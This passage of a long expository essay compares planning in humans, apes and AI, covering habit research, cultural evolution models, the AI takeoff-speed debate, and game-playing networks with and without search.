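steps. With 1,000 sequences and ten options per step, it can look three steps ahead. If it can safely ignore all but five options, it can look about four steps ahead. With three options it can look six steps ahead, and with two it can look ten. Doubling the number of sequences adds only a third of a step when there are ten options, and one step when there are two.

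Planning depth therefore rises faster and faster as pruning improves, much like the geometric series that a reader proposed to Ruthenis. A species that slowly got better at ignoring bad options could quickly gain a lot of depth without any new mechanism.

But people don't always prune well. Huys and colleagues had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two other boxes, and every move had a fixed gain or loss. Volunteers had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible, so the longest trials had 256 possible sequences of moves. Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

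In the group with the largest loss, people could always avoid it and still earn the maximum. In the other two groups, avoiding the large loss sometimes cost people money, but they were just as likely to stop looking ahead when they reached it. They would accept a loss in a short sequence to reach the gain that followed, but tended to avoid the same moves at the end of a longer one. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than elsewhere. Disliking losses more than they liked gains could not fully explain this.

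Huys and colleagues describe the pruning as a reflex. If they are right, human planning includes a fixed, habit-like response that determines which futures a person considers.

### How much of a day runs on habit

In these experiments, people knew they were supposed to think. Other psychologists have interrupted people during ordinary days to find out how much they do without thinking.

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. They counted an action as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, 35% of actions were habits in a first study of 70 students, and 43% in a second study of 209, which let students list several things they were doing at once. Washing and dressing were habits 88% of the time and school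 work 32%. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, give an overall figure of about 45% for students and members of the public.

This definition is based on repetition, so a student who writes at the same desk every day has a habit, however hard she thinks about the essay. But the diaries suggest that habits need less attention than other actions. In the first study, students were thinking about something else during 60% of their habits and 29% of their other actions. The difference was smaller in the second study, at 51% and 36%.

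For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) messaged 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, people described what they were doing and rated how automatically they had started it, how automatically they were carrying it out, and how far they had intended to do it. Habit had started 65% of the actions, and people were carrying out 88% at least partly automatically. The second figure is higher because someone can decide to visit a friend and then drive there without thinking about the pedals.

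These percentages depend on people's judgement of their own minds. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, report on what appears to be the same group. The average rating for starting an action automatically was 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many of the actions counted as habitual may have been only somewhat automatic. People may also have undercounted their habits. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found that people tend to overlook habit and explain their behaviour by inner states such as mood.

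People often intend to do the things they do by habit. *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) reports that people had intended to do 67% of the things they started or carried out by habit. More than two-thirds of the variation in McLaurin and colleagues' ratings was between different moments in the same person's week, so the results don't divide people neatly into planners and creatures of habit.

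### Patients who couldn't run errands

Some people have trouble organising their actions even when they try. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tested three patients with injuries that included the prefrontal region, at the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, but had severe difficulty with two tests that involved completing several fairly simple tasks in 15 to 30 minutes. In one, they ran errands on a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf, while following rules such as spending as little as possible. They typically spent too long on individual tasks.

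Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it to mind later without a prompt from their surroundings. In an intelligence test, each question serves as a prompt for what to do next, but people out shopping have to think for themselves to stop looking for bread and find out about postcards.

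The patients could solve the problems in an intelligence test but couldn't organise half an hour of easy work, which is a problem for anyone who treats planning and general intelligence as one thing. There were only three patients, though, and their scores don't show that someone with little general intelligence can be good at long-range planning. The patients may also have kept the ability to compare courses of action. Perhaps they could have worked out a sensible order for the errands and then failed to follow it.

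Ruthenis could reply that the patients still had the universal planner and had lost only the part that activates it at the right time. That would fit his caveat that a general component may run only occasionally, but then we couldn't tell what someone could get done from finding the planner in their brain.

### Alarms, contracts and larger steps

Healthy people also forget what they meant to do. Wood and colleagues asked students to keep a diary for one or two days. They gave the students an alarm, had them describe how they would remember each entry, and asked them to sign a contract. Even so, 35 of the 314 students filled in the form incorrectly or after the event, and the researchers had to discard their data.

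An alarm or a calendar supplies the prompt that Shallice and Burgess's patients lacked. A person can decide in March to see a dentist in September, forget about it, and still turn up when the calendar reminds her. A written plan also lets her check the fourth step without remembering the first three.

People can also plan further ahead by using larger steps. A student who wants to be a surgeon might plan to get into medical school, qualify, and then train in a hospital. These three steps are fewer than a practised player considers in a game of four-in-a-row, but they take more than a decade. Her model of the future leaves out nearly everything she will do on any given day, but she can work out the details of each subgoal when she gets to it. A planning depth of five or six moves in a board game therefore doesn't limit how many years ahead a person can plan.

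Institutions handle much of the remaining planning. The medical school has already set the order of subjects and the exam dates, so the student can mostly follow the timetable. A pension scheme can carry out a forty-year plan for someone who rarely thinks about it. Nobody invents all these aids alone, and people's reliance on them is one reason to ask how much of the human lead comes from culture.

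Some aids also make people less flexible. A common one is the if-then plan, such as "if it is seven o'clock, I will go for a run". *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* found that such plans helped people learn a task but made them worse at a later test in which the value of some outcomes had changed. The plans probably led people to learn less about which signal went with which outcome.

### Having the ability and using it

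Even with all this help, people often fail to plan when planning would clearly help. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon asks why people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, or type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course. She lists steps people don't take automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve, deciding how they would know if they had achieved it, and finding out what has worked for others. Instead, they act from habit or impulse, or do something that merely feels connected with the goal, like the imaginary would-be comedian in her essay who prepares by watching old Garfield cartoons.

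Salamon thinks the basic reason people don't find better ways of pursuing their goals is that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". Most ways of pursuing a goal work badly, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong, so she doesn't think the failure requires a special explanation, such as a fear of success. She adds that people's verbal reasoning is much better than the systems that motivate their behaviour. For example, a person can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be unable to feel safe on it.

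The essay relies on everyday examples, which support her point about motivation better than her point about intelligence. If reasoning and motivation are separate, a person could become much better at reasoning and still type with two fingers. Thinking less is also sometimes sensible, though that hardly excuses the missing salary comparison. Rebar describes a 2017 study in which people with an incentive to perform well tended to abandon their habits and deliberate, and those who deliberated did worse.

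A threshold in mechanism concerns the ability to plan, whether or not anyone uses it. One clear case of planning shows that a species has the ability, but a day of habitual behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't. An observer who watched people only while they washed, dressed and drove to work might conclude that they don't plan. Likewise, a crow that has never needed a tool in advance may still be able to plan. It would also be unfair to compare a person's best game of four-in-a-row with a crow's ordinary morning and treat the difference as a gap between species.

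A threshold in what people achieve also depends on how often they use their ability to plan. If people can plan ahead but seldom do, an alarm, a written plan or a good school can greatly increase what they achieve without any change in their brains. A sudden rise in human achievement would then be poor evidence that a new mental component had just appeared.

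## Whether the human lead comes from planning or from culture

Chimpanzees carry tools to termite nests, while humans have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon. Better planning and culture could both help explain this difference. People build on what earlier generations worked out, and other apes accumulate very little knowledge of this kind. Researchers disagree about whether humans have a mental ability that other apes lack, stronger versions of the same abilities, or mainly a better way of learning from each other.

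### A new ability or more of the old ones

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that Darwin was mistaken and that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. They think many animals notice what things look like and which events go together, but only humans reason about relations between relations. Suppose someone has to match two identical shoes with either two identical cups or a cup and a spoon. The two cups are the right answer because they are identical to each other, as the shoes are, even though cups look nothing like shoes. A planner who can do this can borrow a solution from a problem that looks different.

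A single species with a rudiment of the ability would refute the claim, and hooded crows are a candidate. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that the crows could match pairs in this way without training on relations. But the crows may have used a simpler cue, such as how uniform each pair looked, which is how Penn and his colleagues explained some earlier successes.

In 2022, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed a different component, people's ability to compose short mental programs out of symbols. For example, a person can remember a square as "draw a line, make a quarter turn, and do that four times" instead of as four separate lines. In one experiment, people and baboons had to pick the odd one out from six four-sided shapes. People found this much easier when the shapes were regular, like squares, but regularity didn't help baboons in the same way.

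Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that humans need only a greater capacity to process information, not a new component. Monkeys, for instance, have learned to produce nested sequences, in which two kinds of bracket open and then close in reverse order. Some researchers had thought only humans could do this, but the monkeys mainly needed extra practice. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a small increase in capacity could still have a large effect, because someone who can keep only three things in mind can't solve a problem that requires four. There could then be a sharp threshold in which problems can be solved, even without a sharp change in the underlying mechanism.

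If Penn or Dehaene is right, no amount of training will give an ape the missing ability, but if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, apes should solve small versions of the same problems and fail as the problems get bigger.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the idea that the main difference between humans and other apes is social. They gave 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans ten tasks about the physical world and six about other people. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same amount on both types of task.

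On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. These are some of the individual results:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Keep track of a reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
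| Compare quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Tell useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Find a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The difference was largest for learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for absorbing culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on some tasks were not generally more likely to do well on the rest.

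But the children also did better than the apes on some physical tasks, such as finding a reward by the noise it made. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might be specialised for reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. A human also gave all the demonstrations, and apes might learn more from other apes, though Herrmann and colleagues found no sign of this in earlier studies that used the same social tasks.

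None of the 16 tasks tested planning for the future, and the children were younger than the three-year-olds who could only guess which tool they would need later. The study therefore suggests that humans are ahead in social learning before they can plan well. It doesn't show whether children later become better planners because their brains grow or because other people teach them.

### Clever people in unfamiliar places

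The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which groups of capable adults couldn't work out how to live somewhere new, which count against the idea that people owe their success to individual intelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his *The Secret of Our Success* describes European explorers who usually starved when stranded in unfamiliar places, even with plenty of food around them. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gives the example of Sir John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for centuries. Franklin's men could plan as well as anyone, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

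Stories like these are selective, because explorers who coped are less memorable. They also show only that intelligence isn't enough on its own. It is still necessary, since a chimpanzee wouldn't have learned to make a harpoon even with an Inuit teacher.

The brain must therefore have changed. Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal*, a review of a book by the biologist Kevin Laland, reports that human brains are more than three times the size of chimpanzee brains and are structured differently. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues suggest that brains grow to store and manage more information. On this view, having more to learn made a bigger brain worth its drawbacks, and a bigger brain allowed people to learn more. Henrich says in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that genes and culture have influenced each other in this way for over a million years.

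A feedback loop lasting a million years doesn't require a component that appeared all at once. It could have started with an ape that was only slightly better at copying others. Ruthenis could still be right that culture needed his general component first.

### A wheel that nobody understood

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. They gave French university students a wheel with a weight on each of its four spokes. The students tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding the weights along the spokes.

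The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. The average speed of the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154, so this was roughly 70% of the possible improvement.

The students also answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. Each answer depended on either how close the weights were to the axle or whether the wheel was heavier on one side. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.47, so the students' understanding hadn't improved even though the wheels had.

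In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

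A chain of people can therefore reach a good design that nobody foresaw, as natural selection does. So when archaeologists find a sophisticated tool, it doesn't prove that its makers were sophisticated planners.

But the wheel was an unusually favourable case for trial and error. The students knew the goal, saw the result of every attempt within minutes, and could benefit from small changes. Even so, they used intuition to choose promising arrangements instead of trying them at random. By contrast, half a nuclear power station produces no electricity, so its builders can't arrive at a working one by keeping whichever partial version generates the most. They have to foresee how the parts will work together. Culture may explain how people came to have metallurgy and physics, but building the first reactor still required planning.

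### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A society can also lose technology it once had. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) discusses Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer over thousands of years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

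Henrich explains this with a model in which individual ability never changes. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Results also vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

The learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, where β sets the spread. The best of N learners is expected to be β ln N above the average.

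The next generation copies that best learner and falls short by α − 0.577β on average. The average skill therefore rises by β ln N and falls by α − 0.577β, which gives

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays level when this is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population size:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 8 and β is 1, the critical size is about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87 each generation, and with 800 it falls by 0.74. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any one skill. Although the learners in both populations are equally able, over the centuries the larger population improves its tools and the smaller one loses them.

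Near the critical population size, skill changes slowly. A population of 1,700 gains about 0.015 per generation and one of 1,650 loses about as much, so it would take many generations to notice whether a population was above or below the threshold. If a small improvement in ability lowers α from 8 to 7.9, the critical size drops to about 1,515, and a population of 1,600 goes from slowly losing the skill to slowly improving it. Apes that became slightly better at copying could therefore cross the threshold without acquiring any new mental component.

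Harder skills need far more people to sustain them, since each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the critical size by about 2.7. *Chapter 13 Demography* simulates the model and gets critical sizes of about 639 when α is 7 and 4,806 when α is 9, close to the formula's 616 and 4,550. It also points out that teaching could make a skill easier to copy, so a smaller population could sustain it.

### Objections to the model

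The model depends heavily on its assumption that people copy the best person available. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies suggesting that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. In the paper's simulations, population size did not affect skill if everyone learned only from a parent or copied the most common behaviour.

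Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If people copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole expression for Δz̄ is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the critical size stays the same. This answers the objection for societies that mix both kinds of copying, but not for those where people copy only their parents or the majority.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats skill as fixed once someone has copied it, although people can improve by practising. A shrinking population could spend more time on training, or keep using its nets and accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler method. Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, while other researchers measure complexity by the number of parts in a tool or by how those parts depend on each other. The effect of population size may not hold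 under those definitions.

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, add that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill. They contrast it with the hypothesis that people make more elaborate tools where getting food is riskier. Henrich rejected environmental explanations for Tasmania because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold, made bows, barbed spears and nets. But the Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with the mainland, so this comparison fits his explanation without proving it.

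The evidence from other places is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger populations in Oceania had more complex fishing tools, but Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the archaeological and ethnographic record as a whole contradicts the model. It is still mathematically possible for long-run results to differ sharply without any difference in individual ability. It is much less certain that this happened in Tasmania, or when human ancestors drew ahead of other apes.

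### Learning to plan from other people

Planning itself may be partly cultural. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed that the apparent general ability to plan is a collection of separate habits that people learn from each other because others approve of them. For example, a school leaver who applies to university may seem to be pursuing a long-term goal but be applying mainly because everyone else does. On this account, habits that led to success gained status and spread over thousands of years, so people now behave as if they were planning.

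This would explain how people learn to do things that bring a benefit only much later. So much happens between ordering a cake and getting it a week later that the connection is hard to learn from experience, but people can easily copy someone who orders cakes in advance.

The proposal rests mainly on the writer's observations of their own thoughts. It explains how people apply to university better than how they play a new board game, where they consider sequences of moves that nobody has taught them. Even if people get most of their long-range plans from culture, they probably need some ability to look ahead in order to adapt those plans when circumstances change.

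### What the step from chimpanzees to humans implies for AI

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence that AI could improve very suddenly. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued against this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two later debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and it selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. People with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power stations. He concludes that there must be some small change to a mind that opens up many new domains at once, and that AI developers might come across one too.

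Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because being good at it never helped their ancestors reproduce. An ability that isn't being selected for or deliberately improved can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to increase more smoothly.

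Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because, even if evolution selected for something else, that doesn't tell us how smoothly AI will improve when developers aim for usefulness. He added that if evolution could produce general intelligence without selecting for it, the necessary change may be fairly easy to find.

Human evolution is the only case we have, and it fits both readings. Yudkowsky is right that selection for usefulness doesn't guarantee smooth progress. But brain size tripled, so it is doubtful that the change was small, and he attributes to brains a difference in impact that built up largely through culture.

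The economist Robin Hanson has long emphasised this last point. Once our ancestors could reliably pass on what they had learned, achievements could accumulate over generations even if individual minds stayed the same. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that this makes evolution a poor guide to AI. Each human brain has to start learning from scratch, so progress was bound to accelerate once people could build on what others had learned. Pope sees no comparable step ahead for AI training, because developers don't discard everything a system has learned each time they improve the training method.

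Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that part of the human jump can't happen twice. People went from having no theory of biology to understanding natural selection, and later refinements are unlikely to matter as much. This may be true of biology, but we can't judge the importance of theories that nobody has thought of yet.

The cultural explanation doesn't rule out another jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises the possibility that AI developers will overlook a simple but powerful change to their systems and later get a sudden improvement from it, as evolution did when apes became better at accumulating culture. A commenter on the essay agreed that such changes probably existed for chimpanzees, but asked why human developers would fail to find similar ones in AI.

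Christiano now expects much faster progress than he once did. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He expects this speed mainly because AI is starting to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures). This feedback loop is like the one between brains and culture but far quicker, and it doesn't require a new mental component.

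In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He could still be proved wrong if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and transforms the economy at once, because there may be no time for the slower doubling.

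## Game-playing programs with and without search

Engineers can turn off the ability to look ahead in many chess and Go programs, leave the rest of the program intact, and measure how much worse it plays. The same experiment is impossible with people, because nobody can remove a person's ability to look ahead without affecting the rest of their experience.

### How a policy guides a search

These programs contain a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates how the game will end. The program could play the most probable move without searching, but it usually uses both outputs to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time.

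Each round of the search starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. At every step it takes the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found beyond that move, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times the search has tried all moves from this position. c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the path. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

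Suppose values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c is 1. The policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 rounds, the search has tried A 89 times, with an average value of 0.55, and B 11 times, with an average of 0.50. The formula gives A about 0.64 and B about 0.67, so the search tries B next, even though B's average is slightly lower. If B then turns out to lead to good positions, the search will choose it over A, the move the policy preferred.

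In 2017 DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games for every one it loses, so a lead of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search.

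### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, set out to build a strong chess player that never searches. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move. This produced about 15 billion judgements, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the judgements. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest.

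The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the rating against people grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this claim goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run higher than those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. Even so, the network plays very well, and it doesn't do so by recalling memorized positions. It solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only about 1% of the starting positions were in its training data.

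Ruoss and colleagues also tested two programs that learn by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| How the program chose its move | AlphaZero: rating | AlphaZero: puzzles solved | Leela: rating | Leela: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Best-valued position one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
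| Tree search, 400 rounds | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

With search, Leela should score about 96% against its own policy. Looking one move ahead recovers between a fifth and a third of the strength lost without search, though part of this gain may come from using the value output instead of the policy.

Networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2,374 for the policy of a new Leela network and 2,466 when it looks one move ahead. These ratings are roughly comparable with those in the table because the paper sets its scale by Ruoss and colleagues' network, at 2,299. Looking one move ahead, the new network therefore matches AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search. Its policy needs less than 2% as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' network. Search still improves the new network's play, and Leela, using the network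 with search, won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

### Storing the results of search

A network can play this well without searching because its training included the results of earlier searches. Ruoss and colleagues' network was trained on Stockfish's searches, and Leela's policy is trained on Leela's own. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that, for each position in Leela's practice games, engineers train the policy to match the share of visits that the search gave each move.

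Suppose the search in the earlier example continues to 400 rounds and ends with 100 visits to A and 300 to B. Training then moves the policy from 80% for A towards 75% for B. In the next similar position, the policy favours B before the search begins, so the search can use its rounds to explore the positions that follow B. The results become the next training targets. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds that the network learns little from a search that mostly repeats what the policy already preferred.

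After millions of games, the policy contains much of what the searches found, including consequences many moves away. The driver's habit formed in a similar way, as value spread backwards from her front door. Unlike the habit, the network can also apply what it has learned to new positions.

According to Miłosz and colleagues, storing search in this way has two drawbacks. The practice games contain positions that a player with search reaches, but a player without search makes different mistakes and so reaches different ones. The most-visited move also isn't always the best one for a player who can't search on the next turn.

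### What goes wrong without search

Ruoss and colleagues' network had surprising trouble finishing games it was winning. It often rated several moves close to 100%, and since it kept no record of its earlier choices, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated them all above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The network's rating against humans therefore includes a little help from a program that searches.

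Networks without search can also miss very short tactics. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate immediately, so looking one move ahead would be enough to find it. A Leela network gave the winning move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to fix such weaknesses by having a Leela network practise against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of puzzles with a forced mate in four moves, up from 77%, while its overall strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games.

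These networks may still do some planning without tree search. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others, which found signs that a Leela network represents good moves further ahead in the game. They also cite work showing that the middle layers of such a network often favour the winning move, which the last layer then replaces with a safer one.

### Tasks that need little look-ahead

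Chess needs a lot of search, either during the game or beforehand, but many other games need surprisingly little. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) examines why learning programs that explore at random master some games and fail completely at others. It maps every possible state of 155 short tasks based on Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles.

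For each action in each state of 155 tasks, researchers calculated the average total reward an agent would get if it took that action and acted at random from then on. Always choosing the action with the highest average produced perfect play in 104 of the tasks, or 67%. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found perfect play within five million steps in 95 tasks, and the simple rule worked in 80 of those. The rule worked in only 24 of the 60 tasks that PPO failed to master.

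An agent following this rule compares its options again at every step. It assumes random behaviour only for that comparison and doesn't itself behave randomly.

Imagine a building with ten rooms in a row. Each room has two doors, one leading onwards and the other out into the street, where the game ends. In one version of the game, there is a coin behind every correct door. A visitor who takes the correct first door and then chooses at random will collect on average

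1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512

coins, or just under two. If she takes the wrong door, she gets nothing. Trying each door once is enough to tell which is better.

In another version, the only coin is behind the last correct door. The correct first door is now worth 1/512 of a coin on average, and the wrong one is still worth nothing. The rule still works if she knows these averages exactly, but she would usually need hundreds of random attempts to notice the difference.

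Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, the effective horizon, takes account of this. Their test program tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one at random m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are A actions to choose from at each step, one decision costs A^k × m attempts. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives the program at least an even chance of finding perfect play for the whole task. The effective horizon is then

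H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

H is the depth of a full search that would take the same number of attempts, because A^k × m equals A^(k + log_A m). With a coin behind every correct door, k and m can both be 1, so H is 1 + log₂ 1 = 1. With a single coin at the end, the program can try every sequence of nine doors and guess the tenth, which gives it an even chance of finding the coin. H is then about 9, nearly the full length of the task.

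Delaying a reward does not by itself change H. If a cashier hands over all the coins at the end of the first version, the averages stay the same and H is still 1. The visitor can act perfectly for a reward ten steps away while examining only her next move.

The rule fails when a move is good only if the agent follows it up correctly. Suppose the left door leads to four more doors, one with ten coins behind it and three with none, while the right door leads to four doors with four coins each. If the second choice is random, the left door is worth 2.5 coins on average and the right door 4, so an agent following the rule picks the right door. An agent that also examines the second choice (k = 2) sees that it can get ten coins by going left.

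Nearly all of the 155 tasks needed only a very small k. The effective horizon also predicted PPO's learning time better than the other measures the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the next best measure.

These tasks contained no chance events. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added chance to the same games by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the tasks, the simple rule still achieved at least 95% of the possible improvement over the worst score. A value of k between two and five was enough for many of the others. The paper also introduced a learning program based on this idea, which succeeded in 85% of the tasks that both PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, had solved, and in none that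 both had failed.

### Do benchmark games resemble the world?

The two-thirds figure comes from a collection of games, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion elsewhere. The tasks lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some to keep the number of states manageable. Video games also tend to reward small steps, so even random play often scores some points. Building a nuclear power station is much more like looking for the single coin behind the tenth door, because the station produces no electricity until it is complete.

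But real agents don't have to assume random behaviour afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues allow any other policy to be used instead, and they found that the effective horizon correctly predicted how much a previously trained policy would help PPO. Similarly, a student choosing between two medical schools can let her study habits and the timetable determine what she does after she enrols, so she only has to compare how things usually turn out at each school. This fails when the usual way of continuing is wrong, as it was for the driver on the evening the bridge closed.

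### Planning that nobody built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) developed the type of network that Bush and colleagues later examined in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network repeats the same internal computation several times before each move, and they trained it by reward alone. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. Three rival designs with a structure meant for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

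Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they made the trained networks wait up to ten steps before moving. The networks received no new information, but solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. On the hardest levels, a larger network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours.

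A sophisticated set of learned habits might also produce such behaviour, so later researchers examined the network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues decoded planned pushes from this activity and found that they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes from both ends, and they became more accurate when it had more time before acting.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes guided the network's moves by making 200 levels in which one box could take a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. They then altered its activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. The network solved the level by the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Random changes of similar size had this effect in 4% to 32% of cases. In similar levels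 where the choice was about the player's route, the intended change worked at least 90% of the time.

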